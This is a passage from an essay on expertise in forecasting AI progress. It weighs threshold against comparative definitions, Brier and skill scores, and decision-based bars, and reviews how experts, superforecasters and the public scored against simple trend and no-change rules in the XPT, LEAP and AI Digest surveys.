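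A threshold that rises as new evidence becomes available is still absolute in the sense that matters for the threshold definition, provided it is set by what the evidence and methods of the period made possible. Other people's performance then has no effect on it. A threshold set by the scores people actually achieve is a comparison, even if the comparison class is demanding. If everyone in Ptolemy's time had stopped observing the sky carefully, a threshold based on their scores would have fallen, but one based on what a careful observer could have found out would have stayed the same.

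A threshold set close to the best achievable score measures how well people use their evidence, not how reliable their answers are. One of Dunn's two birdwatchers made perfect use of a weak clue and scored 0.21, where lower scores are better. The other scored 0.17 by making poor use of a strong clue that allowed a score of about 0.05. Only the second watcher passes a fixed threshold of 0.20, but only the first passes a threshold set close to the best score their clue allowed.

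A defender of the threshold view could use both bars. A fixed minimum, such as doing better than guesswork, would exclude Gall and admit Ptolemy on the positions of the planets. A higher bar that depended on the available evidence would exclude people who beat guesswork but make poor use of their evidence. Using both bars handles the historical cases better than using either alone, but the defender would concede something to Watson, because the higher bar is not a fixed level of reliability.

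### A best forecaster and no experts

Under the combined definition, a subject can have a best performer but no experts. In the example of A and B, AI forecasting is such a subject if the bar is the trend rule's score of 0.20. B outperforms A and the laypeople but falls short of the bar, so B is the best forecaster but not an expert.

Weiss and Shanteau would reject this description, since for them the best performers are the experts. But the best in a group may not be good in absolute terms. Vienna presumably had a best phrenologist, though phrenology doesn't work, and the tallest child in a class may not be tall. The combined definition separates who is best from whether anyone is good enough, and a tournament's ranking shows only who is best. Under the comparative definition, a subject has experts as long as some people are well ahead of the rest, even if those experts would all have done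 better by following a simple rule.

A subject without experts under the combined definition can gain them if the best forecasters improve, or if new evidence makes the future easier to predict. A subject can also have experts on some questions but not others. Goldman notes that weather forecasts one or two days ahead are quite accurate, while forecasts eight days ahead are not. The same meteorologist could therefore be an expert on tomorrow's weather but not on next week's. Goldman adds that economists' limited success at prediction does little to undermine their expertise on other economic questions.

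## Where the bar could be set for forecasts about AI

Neither Goldman nor Grundmann says how reliable an expert must be. Grundmann gives only one figure when he discusses the threshold. As an example, he says that someone whose reliability is below 0.5 is unreliable in an absolute sense. To decide whether A or B is an expert, we need a more definite threshold. Forecasting offers several possible thresholds, some much harder to meet than others.

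### Right more than half the time

A natural bar for yes-or-no questions is being right half the time, because anyone who falls below it does worse than a coin flip. If A's favoured answer is right 64% of the time, as in the earlier example, A passes despite a Brier score of 0.30.

Many questions about AI have more than two possible answers. Suppose forecasters must name the year, from 2027 to 2036, in which some event will first happen. Someone who guesses at random will be right one time in ten. A forecaster who is right three times in ten does three times as well as chance, but is still wrong most of the time. A layperson would not do better by believing the opposite of the forecast, since ruling out 2031, say, leaves nine other years.

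Splitting the question into ten yes-or-no questions, one for each year, sets the bar far too low. A forecaster who names the wrong year gets only two answers wrong, the "yes" for that year and the "no" for the year the event happened. Someone who never names the right year therefore has a truth-ratio of 0.8, and the forecaster who is right three times in ten has 0.86. Both score lower than someone who answers "no" every time, who gets 0.9.

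The same problem arises whenever one outcome is much more common than the other. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, includes an invented year of rain forecasts, of which 83% are right. In that year, someone who forecast no rain every day would have been right 71% of the time. Numerical questions raise a different problem, because almost every forecast of a company's revenue is wrong by some amount. Someone must decide how close a forecast has to be to count as right before "more than half" can be used as a threshold.

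### Always 50%

A bar for probabilities could require forecasters to beat someone who always says 50%, which means scoring below 0.25. B passes and A fails. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Baseline score that also covers questions with several answers. It compares each prediction with a "chance" forecast that spreads probability evenly, so each of ten possible years would get 10%.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay on judging forecasts, calls the 50% forecaster a natural baseline but not a very helpful one. Most lists of questions are lopsided, which makes this baseline easy to beat. If only one event in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09. A forecaster who scored 0.20 on the same list would beat the 50% forecaster but do much worse than someone who knew only how often such events occur.

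### "Nothing changes"

Meteorologists have long used stronger rules. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) explains that they usually compare forecasts with either climatology, the long-run average, or persistence, the assumption that present conditions will continue. AI has no settled long-run average, but anyone can compare forecasts about it with the assumption that nothing will change.

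On questions about whether something new will happen by a certain date, this rule gives 0% every time. It scores 0 whenever the event does not happen and 1 whenever it does, so its average Brier score equals the share of events that happen. How demanding it is therefore depends on the pace of change:

- In a slow-moving subject where 5% of the events happen, the rule scores 0.05. A forecaster who knew that rate but could not tell one question from another would say 5% each time and score 0.0475, which is hardly better.
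- In a fast-moving subject where 60% of the events happen, the rule scores 0.60. Even the laypeople in the example, who score 0.40, would beat it.

The rule is harder to beat than a constant 50% when fewer than a quarter of the events happen, and easier when more do.

In AI forecasting, predicting no change works badly on some questions and well on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for 2025 with the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 48 percentage points, while the median forecast of 60% missed by about 13. The share of Americans who named computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem rose only from about 0.4% to about 0.6%. There, a forecast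 of no change would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast of 2% missed by about 1.4.

When the rule wins, the result may therefore reflect the choice of questions more than the forecasters' skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives this as part of the reason simple rules did well in its 2022 tournament, where many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

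In a fast-moving subject, by contrast, forecasters can clear this bar with poor forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The median forecast was years too late, but it was still closer than a forecast of "nothing changes" because it predicted a large rise.

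### "The trend continues"

Extending a trend is usually a better rule when change is fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of AI capability. Systems had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so extrapolation adds about 1.65 units over three years. Anyone can do this calculation without knowing why AI improves. To beat the extrapolation, a forecaster has to know something about when or how progress will depart from the trend.

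Beating trend extrapolation is a demanding bar when progress is steady, however fast, because few forecasters will have anything to add to the trend. The bar is easier to clear when the pace changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. AI companies' revenue is an example. Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and finds that many forecasters assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion. The actual figure a year later, which also included xAI, was $30.4 billion. A forecaster who foresaw only part of the acceleration would have beaten the trend comfortably.

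"The trend" can also be defined in more than one way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the best scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. A straight line through those points would pass 100% within two years, which is impossible. Someone has to choose a curve, a period to fit it to, and a way of turning the result into probabilities before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, a critic could always find a trend that would have beaten the forecaster.

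### The skill score

The skill score puts all these comparisons on one scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score, so a forecaster who equals the reference has a skill of 0 and a perfect forecaster has a skill of 1. For example, B's skill against a constant forecast of 50% is 1 − 0.22/0.25 = 0.12.

| Reference | Its Brier score | A's skill (A scores 0.30) | B's skill (B scores 0.22) |
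|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trend rule | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a lesson on checking weather forecasts, says that if a forecast's skill score is negative, one might as well use the standard forecast instead. On that advice, a layperson who can apply the trend rule has no use for either forecaster, unless the forecaster knows something that the rule leaves out.

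A skill of 0.12 may be better than it sounds. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that the top of the scale represents perfect foresight, which even the best forecaster often cannot reach. It would be fairer to measure progress towards the best score that the available evidence allows. If that score were 0.18, B would have made 43% of the possible improvement on a constant 50%, but if it were 0.10, only 20%. Wheatcroft points out that nobody knows the best attainable score in practice, so this measure is never available.

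Skill scores are also biased when there are few forecasts. Wheatcroft shows that if two systems for forecasting quantities are equally good, the expected skill score of one against the other is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2) for *N* forecasts, when it should be 0. This is −0.02 for 100 forecasts and −0.25 for ten. Brier skill scores are biased too. A forecaster with a short record may therefore appear worse than a rule even when the two are equally good. The difference between the forecaster's score and the rule's does not have this bias.

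### Accurate enough to improve a decision

People usually want forecasts to help them make decisions, and some decisions need very little accuracy. Suppose a company can pay 1 for a precaution, such as an extra check on payments, that averts a loss of 20 from AI-assisted fraud. If the chance of fraud is *p*, doing nothing costs 20*p* on average, so the precaution is worth taking when *p* is above 5%. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the general rule that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it averts.

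At a 10% chance of fraud, doing nothing costs 2 on average, and at 40% it costs 8, so the company should pay for the check in both cases. A forecaster who cannot tell 10% from 40% may still be good enough for this decision. Confusing 2% with 10% would be worse, because at 2% the check costs more than it saves. The Brier score, however, penalizes the first mistake more. Saying 40% when the true chance is 10% adds 0.09 to the expected score, while saying 10% when the true chance is 2% adds only 0.0064.

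A forecaster can therefore fail a bar based on the Brier score and still be valuable to the company, or pass it and be useless. Suppose the company faces 100 occasions, half with a 1% true chance of fraud and half with a 20% chance. The table shows what happens if the company acts whenever the forecast is above 5%.

| Forecasts | When the true chance is 1% | When the true chance is 20% | Average Brier score | Average total cost |
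|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall rate every time | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.094 | 100 |
| An exaggerating forecaster | 2% | 60% | 0.165 | 60 |
| A more accurate forecaster | 6% | 20% | 0.086 | 100 |

The exaggerating forecaster has by far the worst Brier score but saves the company 40, because the 2% and 60% forecasts fall on the correct sides of 5%. The more accurate forecaster saves nothing, because a forecast of 6%, though only slightly too high, leads the company to pay for the check every time.

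Even this bar involves a comparison with a rule. Richardson measures the value of forecasts against the cheaper of two policies that need no forecasts, always taking the precaution and never taking it. Here, always taking it costs 100 and never taking it costs 210. With perfect foresight, the company would pay for the precaution only when fraud was coming, at a cost of 10.5. The exaggerating forecaster saves 40 of a possible 89.5, or 45%. If the chance of fraud were above 5% on every occasion, a forecaster could improve on always taking the precaution only by predicting individual cases well enough to bring some of them below 5%.

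The bar also depends on how the cost of acting compares with the loss it could prevent. If the check cost 10 instead of 1, the company should act only above 50%. If it then acted on the exaggerating forecaster's 60%, it would spend 500 on checks and lose 10 to fraud, whereas never checking would cost 210. Richardson cites ratios of cost to loss of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. He also shows that the Brier skill score equals the overall value of the forecasts to a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bar based on the Brier score can therefore be read as a decision-based bar for such a group, but not for any one member of it.

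Rare events can make the decision-based bar very demanding. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out when warnings are cheaper on average than never acting. The hit rate is the share of events that a warning preceded, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which there was also a warning. If *r* is the ratio of cost to loss and *s* is how often the event occurs, then

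hit rate ÷ false alarm rate must exceed [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*]

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 20, warnings of an event that occurs one time in 100 are worth acting on only if the hit rate is more than 5 times the false alarm rate. If the event occurs one time in 1,000, the hit rate must be about 53 times the false alarm rate. A forecaster who warns of rare AI disasters may therefore need to be extremely discriminating for the warnings to be worth acting on. This assumes that the user cares only about average cost. Stephenson finds that someone who mainly wants to avoid very large losses should accept more false alarms.

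### Comparisons with rules instead of people

Most measurable bars are therefore comparisons with a rule instead of with other people. Someone who holds the comparative view could conclude that the threshold view is a version of it, because defenders of the threshold view object to ranking A against laypeople but then rank A against a line on a graph. They also have to say which rule A must beat, which is as awkward as saying which people A must beat.

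The two definitions still differ, because a rule does not get better or worse when people do. If laypeople improved from 0.40 to 0.20, B's skill against them would fall from 0.45 to −0.10, but B's skill against a constant 50% would still be 0.12. Metaculus reports both kinds of comparison, and its Peer score measures each prediction against other people's predictions on the same question. A forecaster in a strong field could have a positive Baseline score and a negative Peer score. Both definitions require a forecaster to beat some alternative, but only the comparative definition makes that alternative depend on how well other people perform.

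Some rules blur the distinction between beating a rule and beating other people. Copying the market price, the benchmark in *The copier line*, is a mechanical rule, but its accuracy depends on the people who trade. If most laypeople began to follow the trend rule, beating it would be nearly the same as beating most people.

A defender of a truly absolute bar can reply that a Brier score measures how far forecasts are from the truth, without comparing them with a rule. On the Brier Index, a percentage scale that Kučinskas and colleagues derive from the Brier score, perfect foresight scores 100%, A about 45% and B about 53%. A bar at 60%, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.16, would exclude A, B and the trend rule. Even when a forecaster is measured against a rule, the forecaster's reliability does not depend on that rule.

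The usual objection to a fixed number is that it ignores difficulty. In *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, a study of economic forecasts, Zarnowitz (1967) calls zero error an unattainable ideal and wants more realistic criteria that allow for how hard a quantity is to forecast. A defender of the fixed number can accept that nobody may be able to reach 60% on hard questions about AI, and conclude that those questions have no experts yet. A layperson who relies on a bad forecast suffers the same loss whether the forecaster was careless or the question was impossible to answer.

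That leaves the choice of 60% over 55% or 70% unjustified. A particular decision can justify a bar. In the fraud example, the 5% comes from the cost of the check and the size of the loss, and doesn't depend on how good other forecasters are. But that bar applies only to that decision, so the exaggerating forecaster is good enough when the check costs 1 and worse than having no forecaster when it costs 10.

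## How forecasters of AI have scored against the public and against simple rules

Researchers scored political experts against the public and against simple rules long before anyone scored forecasts about AI. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On most questions, the experts gave a probability to each of three outcomes: no change, more of something (such as economic growth), or less of it.

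The forecasters Tetlock studied did barely better than someone who gives each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance, and worse than simple rules that extend recent trends. Tetlock estimated that even the best human forecasters could predict no more than about 20% of the variation in outcomes. The simple rules predicted 25% to 30% of it, and formal statistical models about 47%.

Tetlock's experts easily beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings, but they did no better than specialists from other fields, who answered as informed amateurs. Under the comparative definition, they were therefore experts relative to the students but not relative to the informed amateurs. As a group, they also fell short of a threshold set by the trend rule.

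Forecasters of AI have usually beaten the public, but their record against simple rules is more mixed. They have forecast well on some questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts (specialists answering questions in their own field) were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly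 the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

Individual participants were still less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, since individual errors in opposite directions partly cancel. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. A typical participant therefore resembles forecaster B, who is much more accurate than laypeople but less accurate than the trend rule.

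These comparisons pool all the subjects, but the results on the AI questions look different. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
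| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each question had simply asked whether AI would do this well, the domain experts' probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The no-change rule, which gives such advances no chance, would score 1. Both groups would therefore do better than the rule on these four outcomes, although it beat them overall. The pooled result doesn't show that assuming no change predicts AI progress better than experts do.

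Four outcomes are also weak evidence about anyone's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees some unlikely events happen, and these four outcomes were hardly independent. The same advances in language models raised scores on all of them, so someone who underestimated those advances would be wrong on all four.

The superforecasters expected less change than the domain experts in climate technology too, but there their forecasts were more accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the domain experts' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters' better results on climate technology may explain why the two groups tied overall even though the superforecasters did worse on AI.

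### Earlier tests on AI alone

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had found the same kind of error a year before the XPT. In mid-2021 he ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores for the following summer. The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. They missed by 38 percentage points, only slightly better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 43. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%.

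Forecasters' predictions were again too low in Steinhardt's follow-up for 2023. AI experts' predictions were even lower, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In the XPT, by contrast, the domain experts came closer than the superforecasters, so neither group has been consistently better at predicting AI progress.

Larger collections of questions are more informative. Metaculus analysed all the AI-related forecasts on its platform and found that its crowd forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. According to a separate analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, earlier studies found Metaculus's AI forecasts significantly better than chance but worse than the site's average across all subjects. AI questions may be harder than the others, so the below-average result doesn't show that the forecasters were less skilled at them.

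One early survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts "just right" overall. The milestones were much more varied than scores on a few tests, and a researcher could predict language milestones too late and robotics milestones too early and still be about right on average.

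### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

The best results come from forecasts made a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's analysis covers five tests of AI ability. One is OSWorld, the test of computer use described earlier, and the table shows the other four.

| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
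|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast beat a forecast of no change on every test, usually by a wide margin. On FrontierMath it missed by 0.7 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 16.7. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, the only test on which the forecasters were clearly too optimistic, where the median missed by 7.1 points and no change would have missed by 9.2. The median forecast's largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking. Epoch AI infers from the forecasters' explanations that many did not extend the existing trend, and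 that many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on such a test.

The same people did less well on questions about the wider effects of AI. Their median forecast of the leading AI companies' revenue was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%, although three questions are too few to conclude much.

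No group of laypeople took part in the survey, so it can test forecasters against a threshold but not against the public. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Three of the project's staff, who are known for expecting very rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern about AI, and did worst on the software and research tests, where they expected too much progress.

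Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey, but by March 2026 she thought a forecast she had made that January was much too low. The forecast was of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the best system in January could complete tasks of about five hours half the time. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 because progress might have sped up. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If she is right that 24 hours is too low, her forecast was still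 closer than the trend's.

### The same questions for experts, superforecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same questions about AI to all three groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who make new forecasts every month. Most of the questions can't be scored yet. For example, the median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults.

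In spring 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best system at the time managed 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. By May, before the survey had closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for December.

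Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, thinks that about 6 hours by the end of the year is on track. If so, superforecasters and experts will have beaten the public, but only by about half an hour in an error of two and a half to three hours. A trend rule would do slightly better than any of them. At the long-run pace that Cotra gives, a little under two doublings a year, 1.5 hours in April becomes just under 4 hours in December. (Cotra's pace is for tasks completed half the time, so this assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.)

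The errors on other tests were larger. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, forecasting that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI systems had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

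### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these seven mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one in the 25 years since it announced the prizes. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

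In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. If these proofs settle the question, the experts' forecasts score 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040.

Human mathematicians had produced one solution in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that anyone would find a solution between the survey and the end of 2027 was about 9%. The median expert's forecast for AI was almost the same, at 10%, which suggests that it reflected little of what AI might do.

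However, some of the low forecasts were based on the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Many forecasters took this to rule out 2027 whatever AI achieved. If the question depends on the award, their forecasts may still score well, but those scores would reflect knowledge of the rules rather than of AI.

The experts were no more accurate than the public on this question, so they did not qualify as experts under the comparative definition. They were also far from meeting any reasonable threshold. But their forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, which would score 0.25 or better, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Some individuals did much better than their group, though one question isn't enough to tell whether this was insight or luck.

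Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, surveyed in December 2024, gave an even later median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. In 2025, Todd himself estimated a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

### Company leaders and writers of fast scenarios

Todd judged that AI experts had come closer than the public, that superforecasters had done as well as the public, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. This is one participant's judgement, not a set of scores, and the LEAP results support only part of it. Superforecasters were as close as experts on the spring 2026 question about task lengths. They also revised their general expectations more, raising their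 average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale between 2025 and 2026, while experts raised theirs by 0.20.

Superforecasters may have come closest in predicting when AI systems would beat them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median dates as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026.

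*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's website tracking prominent predictions, gives a less flattering record of the leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the most publicized predictions, so its sample is small and probably skewed towards exaggerated ones.

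The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that is wrong by decades. The leaders score poorly by this method, although several of their dates may have been closer to the truth than the researchers' 2054. The one successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

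*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely rapid within about two years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later revised to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue growth. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

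### Which way the errors run

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. Steinhardt's forecasters, the XPT's participants and the LEAP panel all underestimated scores, as did the AI Digest forecasters on Cybench. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress sped up after 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a test where scores grow exponentially it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

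Forecasters in general don't have this problem. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, covering politics, business and other subjects. Events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time. The study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Such a large set of forecasts can be well calibrated overall even if those about one fast-moving subject are consistently too low.

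Outside test scores, forecasters have erred in both directions. The analysis that Open Philanthropy published found that forecasters on Metaculus underestimated benchmark results but overestimated computing power, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the share was 5.7% by Todd's figures. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

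Political and cultural forecasts have a worse record than technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay that became known for its accuracy. The essay's technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. This fits the earlier point that someone may be an expert on one part of "the future of AI" and not on others.

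A forecast can also predict test scores correctly but be wrong about the work the test is meant to represent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The trend rule does well on the tests but would be a very poor guide to that work. Anyone who sets a threshold for expertise must therefore choose which quantity the trend applies to, and that choice may change how forecasters rank.

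### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Many of the most important forecasts about AI concern dates decades away. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and its experts put it at 6%. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions gave no reason to favor either estimate, because its correlations with their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

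This result shows that skilled and less skilled forecasters disagreed among themselves in much the same way. It doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, partly because a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. To settle the matter, we would need to see whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over thirty, and nobody can do that yet.

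Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback on accuracy and the lack of good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes as obstacles. The rarity of the events is a third. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by the middle of the century. If another forecaster says 3% for 2030 and no catastrophe happens by then, the two Brier scores will differ by less than 0.001. Even many years without a catastrophe would barely separate the two forecasters, though their forecasts might justify very different policies.

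The XPT will provide some evidence about medium-term forecasts in 2030, when more of its questions resolve. On one of these, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Until then, the record covers forecasts of about three years or less, apart from a few early surveys.

### Who beat whom

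Forecasters of AI did well on most tests a year ahead but badly on breakthroughs in mathematics, and superforecasters and experts usually did at least as well as the public. The evidence is thinnest for comparisons on AI questions alone. The wide margin over the public in the XPT is for all its subjects combined, and the few direct comparisons on AI show much smaller differences.

| Questions | Against other people | Against simple rules |
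|---|---|---|
| Tetlock: politics and economics | Experts beat students and tied with informed amateurs | Barely beat equal probabilities; lost to trend rules |
| XPT: 38 questions on all subjects | Superforecasters and domain experts tied, and both beat the public easily | Individuals lost to no change and to the trend; medians may have beaten no change |
| XPT: four AI achievements | Domain experts beat superforecasters; no score for the public | Both beat no change and lost to always 50% |
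| Steinhardt: MATH score for 2022 | No score for the public | Narrowly beat no change |
| Metaculus: questions about AI | No score for laypeople | Crowd forecasts beat naive baselines |
| AI Digest: five tests in 2025 | No score for laypeople | Median forecast beat no change on all five |
| AI Digest: three OpenAI risk ratings | No score for laypeople | Beat no change; about level with always 50% |
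| LEAP: task lengths at the end of 2026 (provisional) | Experts and superforecasters slightly ahead of the public | All beat no change; probably slightly behind the trend |
| LEAP: Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 (if the proofs count) | No clear difference between the groups | Beat no change; lost to always 50% |
| Extinction by 2100, catastrophe by 2050 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

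## Whether being more reliable is enough to replace another person's judgement

A typical XPT participant was far more accurate than the public but less accurate than a trend rule. A layperson who knows this about a forecaster could still defer pre-emptively, adopting the forecaster's opinions outright and setting her own reasons aside. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be justified in doing so just because the forecaster is more reliable than she is.

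### Raz and Zagzebski on replacing one's own reasons

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to explain political authority. In Raz's account, an authority gives people pre-emptive reasons, which replace their other reasons instead of adding to them. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. She still has other reasons, such as her hurry or the risk of a fine, but she doesn't use them to decide.

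Raz also explained that a person normally has authority over others when following that person's directives would help them act better on the reasons that already apply to them than they would on their own.

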